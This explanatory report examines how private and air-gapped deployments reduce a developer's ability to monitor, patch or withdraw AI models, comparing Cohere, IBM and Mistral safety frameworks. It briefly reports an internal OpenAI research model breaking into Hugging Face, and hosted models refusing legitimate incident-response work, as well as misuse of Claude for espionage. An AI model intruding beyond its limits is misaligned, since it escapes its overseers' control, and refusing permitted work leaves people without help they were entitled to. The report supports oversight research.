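# Developer safety oversight when AI models run on customer-controlled infrastructure

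## What changes when an AI model runs on the customer's own infrastructure?

A large language model consists of weights, which are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and software that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone who has the weights in usable form can run the model. Most people who use AI don't have the weights and instead type into a website or app, which sends the text to servers controlled by the developer (the company that trained the model) and returns the answer.

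Many banks, hospitals and government departments want a private deployment, in which the developer supplies a copy of the model and the customer runs it on customer-controlled infrastructure. This means computers, owned or rented, that the customer administers and the developer cannot enter without permission. The developer usually cannot see what people ask the model, and cannot switch it off. Some of the safety measures that developers rely on require one or both of those abilities, so where a model runs affects who can keep it safe.

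### Following one prompt

A bank analyst might ask a model to summarise a client's file and flag anything odd in the recent transfers. The prompt would contain the client's name and account history. Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells to businesses and governments, lists four ways to reach its models on its *Deployment Options* documentation page. One of them, on-premises, includes sites with no outside connection. Counting those sites separately gives five routes for the prompt.

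With developer-hosted access, the bank's prompt goes to servers that Cohere manages. Cohere holds the weights and can read the prompt. Under data commitments last updated in December 2025, Cohere logs prompts and answers and deletes them after 30 days, unless a law, a contract or suspected misuse calls for keeping them longer. Its safety and security teams may review them if they detect possible misuse. Cohere can also stop serving the account. Some enterprise customers get "zero data retention", under which Cohere logs no prompts or answers and says it cannot monitor for misuse in the same way. It allows this only for customers who make additional commitments about their use. A developer can therefore lose much of its view of how its model is used even on its own servers, though it still holds the weights and can stop serving the customer.

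The second route is a third-party cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. Amazon runs the model as a managed service on its own infrastructure, so prompts go to Amazon. Cohere does not receive the prompts, answers or automatic logs. This puts the platform in roughly the position the developer would otherwise have. It has the technical means to inspect traffic or cut off an account, and its own terms govern when it does so. To stop a particular user, Cohere would have to go through Amazon.

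In a virtual private cloud, the bank rents and administers an isolated part of a commercial cloud. The bank installs the model, holds the weights, chooses what to log and decides who may send prompts. The cloud company still owns the machines and could stop the service by suspending the bank's account. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes the data protection as "similar yet somewhat less rigorous" than on the customer's own premises.

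When the model runs on-premises, the bank buys the servers and specialised chips, and the prompt never leaves its network. Only the bank can stop the model, unless the developer has built a lock into the software. Cohere may still receive usage data if the contract provides for it, such as how often people use the model and how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) they send in total. Cohere could then see that the bank's use had doubled, but not what anybody asked.

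An air-gapped site has no network connection to the outside. Even usage counts stay inside unless someone carries them out, and someone has to carry updates in. If the developer discovers a flaw after delivery, the customer's copy keeps it until someone brings the fix to the site.

Open-weight release, in which the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, goes beyond all five. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, described the company's first model this way to a parliamentary inquiry, saying that Mistral gave its models to the world and that anyone could take them, modify them and deploy them wherever they wanted (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). A developer with private customers has more leverage, because it knows who they are, has a signed contract with each, and can refuse to sell them the next version. But none of this gives the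 developer access to the machine where the model is running.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompt, besides the customer | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted access | Developer | Developer, with exceptions | Developer |
| Third-party cloud platform | Cloud provider, by agreement with the developer | Cloud provider, subject to its terms | Cloud provider |
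| Virtual private cloud | Customer, on rented machines | Normally nobody | Customer, or the cloud provider by suspending the account |
| On-premises | Customer | Nobody | Customer |
| Air-gapped site | Customer | Nobody | Customer |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | Depends on where the user runs the model | Whoever runs that copy |

### What the customer receives

The customer downloads the model. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, customers get a licence key and a list of containers when they sign up. A container packages a program with the other software it needs, so that the program starts the same way on any suitable machine. Cohere lists four components in its containers: the models, a serving framework that handles requests, the endpoints that other programs send prompts to, and a framework for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the customer's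 data.

Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* describes how an engineer installs the model. The engineer enters the licence number as both username and password, opens the firewall to two addresses at the registry that distributes the software, and downloads a file of several gigabytes. The engineer can then copy the file "anywhere you want", including to an air-gapped site, and start it with a single command. Cohere's *Private deployments* gives a typical setup time of less than a day.

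Little changes for the bank's programmers. They use the same software library as customers of the hosted service and, as Cohere's *Private Deployment Usage* explains, change two settings. They replace the web address with the bank's own and leave the API key blank. On the hosted service, that key ties each request to an account, which allows the developer to refuse the request. In a private deployment, the licence key controls the download, and Cohere describes no further check once the container is running. This is weak evidence that no such check exists, because an installation guide might not mention one.

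Customers can also use fine-tuning tools to change the model after delivery, and Cohere promises that fine-tuned models, like prompts and outputs, stay entirely within the customer's environment. A few months after delivery, the customer may therefore be running a model that differs somewhat from the one the developer tested and that the developer has never examined.

Developers still learn something about how customers use their models, because their staff often help with the installation. Cohere sends solutions architects to tailor the deployment. Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, said in MAD Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley* (2026) that the company first installs its platform wherever the client chooses and then works with business units to find tasks worth automating. For the shipping company CMA CGM, Mistral automated the checks that come before a port releases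 a shipping container, and left the final decision to a harbour worker. Engineers who build such a system learn a good deal about its intended use, but they are much less able to know what other employees do with the same model a year later.

### Cohere, IBM and Mistral

Cohere, an AI company founded by former Google researchers in 2019, turned towards private deployments for finance, healthcare and government in the second half of 2024. The company told Reuters that these made up roughly 85% of its business by May 2025 (Wang, 2025, *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*). That figure is now a year and a half old, and Cohere has grown a great deal since. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* put annual recurring revenue for 2025 at more than twice the $100 million reported in May. Sacra, an investment research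 firm, repeats the 85% beside customer numbers from October 2026 but gives no new date for it.

When Cohere (2026) announced a funding round in October 2026 with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars, it still called itself a leading provider of "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments". The Canadian government has a $1.6 billion stake, tied to a promise that the company will stay Canadian, according to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026).

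Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, releases open-weight models and sells software and services for using them. Mensch told the inquiry, under oath, that customers of its hosted service pay for the tokens they use, while those who run Mistral's software on their own infrastructure pay for the hardware themselves and pay Mistral a licence fee plus the cost of any services. He did not say how revenue divides between the two, and estimated from memory that public bodies account for about 20% of the software side. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced a €3 billion funding round in September 2026, reports more than 125 large enterprise customers. A sizeable share of them may not run the models themselves, since Mistral is building its own data centres and VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* describes customers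 choosing between Mistral's hardware and theirs.

IBM is a far older and broader American technology company, and its Granite language models are one product line among many. In a business that broad, revenue from private deployment would be a poor indicator of how many models run where the developer can't monitor them.

### Why customers want it

The most obvious reason to run a model on one's own infrastructure is confidentiality. Office prompts often contain sensitive documents, and newer systems need far more data than that. Lacroix told the MAD Podcast that an efficient agent system needs access to all of an enterprise's data. A customer worried only about the developer storing its prompts could ask for zero data retention on the hosted service, but it would still have to trust the developer to keep its word. A model inside the customer's own network never sends the data to the developer.

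Most public statements from customers about their motives are published by the companies selling to them. Mistral's *#1 in Sovereign AI* quotes a BNP Paribas executive who praises "the data control and compliance our business requires". The bank is a credible source on what banks need, but it also owns shares in Mistral.

Regulation also gives businesses a reason to run models on their own infrastructure, sometimes because it leaves their compliance departments with one less supplier to vet. A business that sends personal information to an outside company generally has to sign an agreement on how that company will handle it. Cohere tells customers that private deployments require no such agreement because it will not receive their prompts or outputs.

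Where a model runs matters for both practical and legal reasons. Lacroix said that technology chiefs never want to move data around, so Mistral installs its software where the data already is. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told the same French inquiry that a "sovereign" cloud must keep stored data out of reach of American jurisdiction at all times. She cited the Cloud Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad. A virtual private cloud may not meet that standard, because the four clouds that Cohere names as examples all belong to American companies. A European ministry with this concern would want its own hardware or a European host.

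The last reason, and the one most directly relevant to safety, is independence from a foreign supplier. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that anyone who builds AI into essential services must make sure nobody can cut off access, and insisted that the danger was real, especially in defence. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* attributes the company's growth to Europe's desire for digital sovereignty. The developer's inability to switch off the model is a large part of what these customers are buying. A switch that let the developer stop misuse would make them dependent on the developer again.

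Mensch had a commercial interest in giving this warning, since he asked in the same hearing for European public money to go to European suppliers. The customer's independence is also only partial, because it keeps the copy it has but still relies on the developer for the next model. Developers also have a financial reason to favor the arrangement, because the customer pays for the expensive hardware. Cohere told Reuters that its margins reached 80% as private deployments came to dominate its business, while Mensch put the gross margin on a large hosted service at about 50%. The gap is wide, though the figures come from different companies and may not measure the same thing. Cohere concedes that customers have more to manage even with a virtual private cloud than with a managed service.

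### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Cohere, IBM and Mistral were among 16 companies that agreed in May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The agreement, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how its safeguards will keep risks below them, and say what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments cover only "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced in existence,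 so whether they apply to a given Cohere, IBM or Mistral model can be disputed. The companies also agreed to consider the context in which a model is deployed and how well the safeguards work, but in a private deployment the customer holds much of that information.

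## Which safety measures depend on the developer's access to a running model?

Spotting misuse, banning an account or fixing a flaw after delivery requires continuing access to the running model. In a private deployment, the developer has to ask the customer for that access. The developer does other safety work before delivery. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and test the result. A customer who receives the weights benefits from that work.

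*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out an early version of this distinction. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. The paper separates controls built into the software from "procedural" controls, which are rules about who may use the model and for what. A developer that didn't want its model to diagnose patients could strip medical text from the training data (a software control) or vet users and turn away anyone hoping to make diagnoses (a procedural control). It would also have to prevent users from modifying the model, since someone with a copy could retrain it to undo the software controls.

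When the model runs on the user's own hardware, the software controls remain unless the user removes them. The procedural controls are limited to choosing who gets a copy and perhaps issuing a licence key that expires. Beyond that, Shevlane wrote, there is "no way for the developer to directly monitor and police" what users do. Shevlane called local deployment an uphill struggle for this reason, but accepted that some products need it, such as self-driving cars that can't rely on an internet connection.

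### Measures built into the model

A developer can filter training data by using keyword searches and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to find and remove documents such as detailed attack methods. The model never learns from those documents, so the protection doesn't depend on where it runs. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI rate filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models. In studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts at harmful retraining much better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

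Filtering training data can remove useful information along with the dangerous, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, points out that the same facts about pathogens help both vaccine researchers and people trying to build weapons. Removing all of them would make the model much less useful for medicine. A filtered model can also still use information that a user gives it. Private customers usually install a model to work on their own documents, so a drug company's copy might handle the kind of research that the developer left out of the training data.

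Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. A copy on a bank's server starts out refusing the same requests as the hosted version, but later training can weaken the refusals even when nobody intends it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training. A bank that fine-tunes its copy on old customer letters could weaken its refusals without noticing. When the developer hosts the fine-tuning, it can screen the data and compare the model's safety before and after, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. If the fine-tuning runs on the bank's own machines, the bank would have to do these checks itself.

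Pre-release evaluation is the developer's last chance to withhold a model. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer can make the same decision about a model it plans to deliver to customers, but the evaluation is harder to design. Developers can judge a hosted model together with the filters and monitoring around it, while Tse and colleagues argue that they should judge an open-weight model by what a skilled, well-funded user could get it to do after modifying it. The standard for private deployment probably belongs between these two, because customers can fine-tune the model after the evaluation but few have any reason to attack it.

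### Measures that need continuing access

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why serious risks may appear only after release, even after good testing. Testers can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model, and users find ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to other software. The paper therefore recommends that developers prepare "deployment corrections". These range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, and include limits on how many requests a user can send and restrictions on features or uses. The paper takes its process for using them from cybersecurity. Developers prepare, monitor, act, then restore the service and work out what went wrong.

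**Misuse detection** starts with a classifier that checks each prompt and answer and can block the answer, end the session or alert a human reviewer. A customer can run a classifier too, but a developer that hosts the model can also look for patterns across many requests and many customers. For example, a single request for help managing a mail server looks routine, but a longer record could show that the same account is working through the mail servers of two dozen government offices.

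Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case much like that. A group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage used Anthropic's model Claude to build phishing sites, rewrite malware whenever security products detected it, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

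Anthropic uses **account bans** to cut off people it catches misusing its models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects and investigates activity, attributes it to someone if the evidence allows, bans the accounts and improves its defences. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it said were a subset of its bans in that period.

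These are a company's reports on its own work, and they can't show how much it missed. Detection can also be slow. In one of the September cases, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Still, it is hard to see how Anthropic would have found any of this if Claude had been running on the attackers' own machines. A private deployment does keep out anonymous strangers with new accounts, which removes a good deal of ordinary misuse. But a dishonest employee, an intruder in the customer's network, or the customer itself could still misuse the model.

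**Updated filters** let a developer respond to what it learns. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response. By the end, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), anyone developing a general method of getting past the safeguards would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and ban them before they succeeded. This protection depends partly on somebody watching failed attempts, so a private customer with the same filter but nobody reading its alerts would have a weaker safeguard.

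**Patches** repair faults in the model or the software around it. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government testing body, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another technique, they could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A different agent flaw took longer; SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI learned of it on 4 June and fixed it on 8 June. OpenAI could make both repairs on its own servers, without waiting for customers to install anything.

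**Rollback** means replacing the current version with an earlier one, and **withdrawal** means taking the model out of service. A host can do either centrally, but both can break products that customers have built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses could have come to rely on them. They worried that companies would hesitate longer to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies used every day. In a private deployment, the customer can stop the program, or reinstall an old version if it kept the file. The developer can only recommend these steps, unless the software contains some kind of lock.

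**Incident investigation** requires records of who sent which prompts, what the model answered, which version was running and what the answer led to. On a hosted service, the developer may hold most of these records, but it has far fewer if the customer has zero data retention. In a private deployment, the customer holds any logs that exist, and it may be worried about being sued when it decides whether to share them.

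### What has changed since 2022

The distinction between using a model and holding a copy is now standard. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, defines hosted access as access without possession, which lets the developer restrict and monitor use. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models to which a developer or another upstream party still controls access. Where a partner company holds the weights, they recommended requiring it to comply with the developer's corrections. This recommendation is about the closest their paper comes to covering private deployment, and it depends on the partner keeping its promise.

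Customers who run a model privately can now monitor it themselves, because companies such as Google and Meta have released guard models, which check another model's prompts and answers, for anyone to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes inspecting inputs, filtering outputs and monitoring a model's written reasoning as tasks for whoever deploys the system. It also warns that these safeguards are imperfect, especially against a deliberate attack. Much of what Shevlane treated as lost on a local copy is therefore better described as depending on the customer.

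The activity to monitor has also changed. Shevlane's examples in 2022 were spam and chatbots built on GPT-3. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. A record of a model's actions over days or weeks is therefore probably more valuable than a check on each answer.

Developers have also delayed giving up control. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer with private customers could do something similar by hosting a new model for a few months and delivering copies after the early faults had been found.

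The oldest objection to keeping models under the developer's control is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane took this seriously and replied that governments could set the rules for access. He also argued that handing out copies gives each user freedom to use the technology but no say in how anyone else uses it. That is a fair answer to people who want AI to be more democratic, but a weaker one for a ministry that just wants its own system to keep working.

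In 2026, an internal OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The response team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial hosted models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team then used a self-hosted model, which, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), kept the evidence inside Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face later recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work they reject. This is only one case, but it shows that a developer's control can fail a customer who has a good reason for a request.

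### The measures compared

The ratings in the table are based on what each arrangement makes possible, regardless of the terms of a particular contract. "Connected private deployment" covers a virtual private cloud and on-premises servers with an outside connection. "Provider" means the cloud provider.

| Measure | Developer-hosted | Third-party platform | Connected private deployment | Air-gapped site |
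|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Refusal training | Available | Available | Available, but fine-tuning may weaken it | Available, but fine-tuning may weaken it |
| Pre-release evaluation | Available | Available | Available for the version delivered | Available for the version delivered |
| Misuse detection within one customer | Available if the developer keeps logs | With the provider's help | With the customer's help | With the customer's help |
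| Misuse detection across customers | Available if the developer keeps logs | With the provider's help | Lost | Lost |
| Banning a user | Available | With the provider's help | With the customer's help | With the customer's help |
| Updated filters and patches | Available | With the provider's help | With the customer's help | With the customer's help, after someone carries them in |
| Rollback | Available | With the provider's help | With the customer's help | With the customer's help |
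| Withdrawal if the customer agrees | Available | With the provider's help | With the customer's help | With the customer's help |
| Withdrawal if the customer objects | Available | With the provider's help | Lost, unless a technical lock works | Lost, unless a technical lock works |
| Incident investigation | Available if the developer keeps logs | With the provider's help | With the customer's help | With the customer's help |

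In principle, private customers could restore detection across customers by all sending their logs to the developer, but they would give up the confidentiality that led many of them to choose private deployment.

The losses matter more because developers depend on the measures in the lower part of the table. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that developers relied more on measures applied after deployment than on experimental ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, because they could implement and assess the post-deployment measures more reliably.

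### A flaw found on day 0

Suppose a developer discovers a serious flaw in its model's safeguards on day 0 and needs six hours to prepare a fix. All numbers here are illustrative. On its own servers, the developer needs another six hours to deploy the fix. A customer with a private cloud installs updates every 30 days, and its next maintenance window falls on day 18. An air-gapped site receives a delivery every 180 days. The next is due on day 120, and the site's security staff spend ten days checking it before installing anything.

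| Site (illustrative) | Calculation | Days of exposure | Users | Days × users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Private cloud | Wait until day 18 | 18 | 2,000 | 36,000 |
| Air-gapped | 120 + 10 | 130 | 300 | 39,000 |

The private cloud is exposed for 36 times as long as the hosted service, and the air-gapped site for 260 times as long. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for the next update. If the developer prepared the fix in three hours instead of six, the hosted exposure would fall by a quarter and the other two would not change. For a flaw found at a random point in the cycle, the average wait is half the interval between updates, which is 15 days for the private cloud and 90 for the air-gapped site. A customer that has fine-tuned its copy may need longer still, because if the fix is a new set of weights, the customer has to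 repeat the fine-tuning and test the result.

Private deployment looks better in the last column. Half a day on a service with a million users exposes far more people to the flaw than four months at a site with 300, and the 300 have probably passed some kind of security check. That column may be the better measure for everyday harms, such as bad medical advice. It is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, because the danger could come from one capable person, who could do much more in 130 days than in half a day.

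The developer can also warn its private customers by telephone on day 0, long before the fix reaches them. If the air-gapped site switches the model off on day 1, its exposure falls from 130 days to one, but it goes without the model for 129 days. It could instead limit the model to a few trusted staff, which would preserve some of the service but leave some of the risk.

The calculation also assumes that the developer learns of the flaw. On a hosted service, the developer's own monitoring may detect it. If a flaw appears only in the version that an air-gapped customer has fine-tuned, day 0 comes when someone at the site notices it and decides to tell the developer.

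## What do Cohere, IBM and Mistral promise about deployments they cannot see?

What the developer has asked of staff at an air-gapped site partly determines whether they look for flaws and report them. Cohere tells its private customers that monitoring is their responsibility. IBM and Mistral offer customers software that can help with monitoring, but their main public statements on safety are much less clear about who has to do it.

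All three companies agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and Cohere is the only one that clearly has. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, METR listed Cohere among twelve companies with published policies, and Mistral among six that had agreed to publish a framework but had not yet done so. It noted separately that IBM had summarised its governance practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". The list is now a year old, and Zhipu AI, another of the six, has since changed its name to Z.AI and co-written the framework by Tse and colleagues. Mistral does not appear to have published a framework since then.

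### What Cohere promises private customers

Cohere published version 1.0 of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in February 2025 and promised to update it, but its website still had that version in early December 2026. Most of the framework concerns data, training, testing and security, but two sentences cover who monitors deployed models for misuse.

Where Cohere has "direct visibility" into how people use its models, it looks for malicious prompts and revokes access from accounts that abuse its systems. When customers run a model privately or through a third-party platform, Cohere works with them so that they recognise "their responsibility for implementing appropriate monitoring controls". Cohere doesn't define "appropriate", and it promises only that customers will understand the responsibility. A bank could accept that responsibility and then log nothing, and Cohere would have kept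 its promise but have no way of knowing that the bank wasn't monitoring.

Cohere publishes a security guide and a guide to AI safety for businesses, and will run extra tests with customers that ask for them. Customers can also choose a "Safety Mode", a setting that changes what the model will produce. A publisher might pick the "contextual" mode so that the model can discuss violent historical events, while a company giving the model to its whole workforce might pick "strict", which prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence.

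Cohere makes firmer promises about the security of the software it delivers. Outside specialists try to break into the containers and models before each significant release. Cohere updates the containers with security fixes and supplies new ones if a customer finds a vulnerability. It can keep these promises without seeing customers' prompts because it can look for most vulnerabilities in its own copy of the software, but those checks can't reveal a dishonest employee at a customer such as a bank.

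Cohere lists "unexpected post-deployment usage patterns" among its risks. Its remedies include classifiers, human review of attempts to get unsafe outputs, and analysis of customer feedback. In a private deployment, the customer would have to run the classifiers, review the attempts and decide what feedback to send Cohere.

### Why Cohere thinks malicious use is unlikely

Cohere rates each possible harm by how likely and how severe it would be in the businesses that use its models, and gives four examples.

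| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | Summarising CVs for hiring managers, with the data in a virtual private cloud | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data on-premises | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

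In these examples, both accidental harms, discrimination and insecure code, occur in private deployments, so Cohere did have such deployments in mind. It rates the two malicious uses "low in enterprise contexts" because businesses typically control how staff use company equipment. An employee who asks for malware on a work computer risks being caught and dismissed, unlike an anonymous user of a public chatbot. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

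Cohere's low rating therefore depends on the customer's own controls. The framework describes no step in which Cohere confirms that a particular customer has them. The rating is also hard to apply to people who download Cohere's open models, because they may have no employer watching them. In June 2026 Cohere advertised Command A+, which it called its most powerful language model yet, as "available open-source" on its website.

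### Cohere's release test

Cohere considers a model ready for release when its tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, a standard it calls its "bright line". The chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist.

This promise is useful to a bank that has already tested an older version, because it gives some assurance that an update won't be worse. But the test compares a model with its predecessor and sets no fixed limit on what the model may be able to do. Suppose the old model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests and the new one also refuses 95. The new model hasn't regressed, but if it knows far more chemistry, its five answers could be much more useful to a criminal. Small declines could also add up over several releases if Cohere judged each one insignificant.

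METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve published frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Cohere's framework was one of the three without them. METR also did not count Cohere among the companies with conditions for halting development or deployment.

Cohere deliberately left out such thresholds. It argues that research on whether language models could cause catastrophes is immature and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would occur. On biological weapons, Cohere objects that existing studies consider only access to information, not the other steps an attack would require, and don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere therefore bases its assurance on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Cohere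 (2025) said when announcing the framework that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

The objection about the internet is reasonable, because a model adds little danger if a search engine would have given the same help. But it supports better measurement as much as it supports leaving out thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. This definition includes the comparison, although the difference is still hard to measure. Cohere's own rule would also add a risk to its framework once the evidence was good enough, but Cohere has not published a new version in nearly 22 months.

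### What IBM leaves to customers

IBM responded to the Seoul commitments four days before Cohere published its framework. IBM's response, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), describes its principles, its internal governance programme and a *Responsible Use Guide* for its Granite models. The guide's four steps run from preparing data to continuous feedback and improvement. The response gives no threshold for severe risk and doesn't explain who should monitor a model on a customer's servers.

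The statement does say, in general terms, that AI performs according to how people develop, train, tune and use it. In a private deployment, the customer handles some of the tuning and all of the use. IBM offers tools for this work, including Granite Guardian, a family of guard models that anyone can run under a permissive licence. IBM also lists its watsonx.governance product as one way to put its principles into practice. The February 2025 statement doesn't require customers to use these tools.

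IBM was more specific in its answers to Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades developers on how much they disclose. In CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM said it had no access to outside customers' usage data for Granite through any channel. Much of its business is on-premises, and although it knows who its clients are, it has no figures on how much they use the models. Many other users aren't clients, because IBM posts Granite's weights publicly, and people had downloaded them millions of times.

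IBM said the same about watsonx.ai, even though it owns and operates that service, because its own terms don't permit it to have that data. IBM may therefore lose less oversight than one would expect when a bank moves Granite from watsonx.ai to its own hardware. But the center asked about data a developer can use for purposes such as analytics or training, so automated checks for abuse might still run on watsonx.ai. IBM can also retire a model from watsonx.ai with at least 90 days' notice, which it can't do to a copy on the bank's hardware.

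IBM does set a fixed minimum for release. A model must score at least 0.8 on AttaQ, a public set of test prompts, averaged over seven categories:

- explicit content
- deception
- discrimination
- harmful information
- violence
- substance abuse
- leaks of personal information

IBM reported scores of 0.81 to 0.87 for one Granite 3.0 model, with an average of about 0.85. Because only the average counts, a model can pass with one bad result. If the other six scores had stayed the same, the score for leaks of personal information could have fallen from 0.81 to 0.47 without delaying the release. None of the categories specifically covers biological weapons or cyberattacks, though "harmful information" might include some requests about them.

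After release, IBM relies heavily on people telling it about problems. Outsiders can report a harmful answer from an IBM product, and IBM's security team passes the report to the people who work on Granite. On the website that handles these reports, IBM takes 11 hours on average to send a first response. It asks customers to report through technical support instead. IBM also told the Stanford center that it was setting up a programme that would pay up to $100,000 in rewards over its first year, initially to people who could get harmful answers past Granite Guardian. Reports like these are a good way to find flaws that honest testers can reproduce on their own machines, but they are much less likely to reveal misuse, because the person who knows about it has no reason to report it.

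IBM can also show customers an outside certificate. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's system for managing the development of Granite met an international standard. Because the audit covers how IBM runs its own processes, it can give a customer such as a bank some information about IBM, but it can't show IBM what the customer is doing.

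### What Mistral leaves to customers

Mistral's position is harder to establish, partly because it discloses less. IBM wrote its own answers for the Stanford center. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Mistral did not, so the center's researchers compiled its report from public material. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no disclosed risk thresholds for Mistral Medium 3. It also found that Mistral's terms prohibited customers from testing its products for vulnerabilities, whereas IBM planned to pay outsiders to do this kind of testing on its own products.

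Mistral uses automated moderation to enforce its rules on its own service, except for API access under zero data retention. It also offers a "safe mode" that adds safety instructions to each prompt. Customers have to turn it on, and those who hold the weights can run the model without it.

The documentation for Mistral's newer models is mostly technical. *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the card for a model that Mistral released in April 2026. The summary covers prices, a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the weights, and the addresses that programs use to reach Mistral's services, including two for moderation. It mentions no duty to monitor use. A separate entry, *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, attributes to the card a sentence that gives deployers "primary responsibility" for safety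 controls. However, ConductAtlas notes that it paraphrased the wording and inferred the division of responsibility partly from what such cards usually contain, so the sentence is not reliable evidence of Mistral's own wording or position.

Mistral's moderation services are of limited use to a customer who chose private deployment for confidentiality, because checking a prompt would mean sending it to Mistral. In August 2026 Mistral released a better option for these customers, an open-weight guard model called Shieldstral. The customer writes a rule as a question, and the model returns a yes or no with a safety score (SiliconANGLE, *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models*, 2026). A bank might ask whether a text explains how to break into a computer. The bank would still have to decide which questions to ask and what to do when the answer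 was yes.

In *Child abuse prevention*, Mistral AI promises to take measures against child sexual abuse when it develops, deploys and maintains its models. It has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most advanced ones. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* and *Mistral Medium 3.0* classify the company's recent large and medium models simply as "General Purpose AI Model". If that classification is right, the chapter doesn't apply to them. Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish a framework doesn't depend on how the EU classifies a model.

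### A framework that relies on the developer's servers

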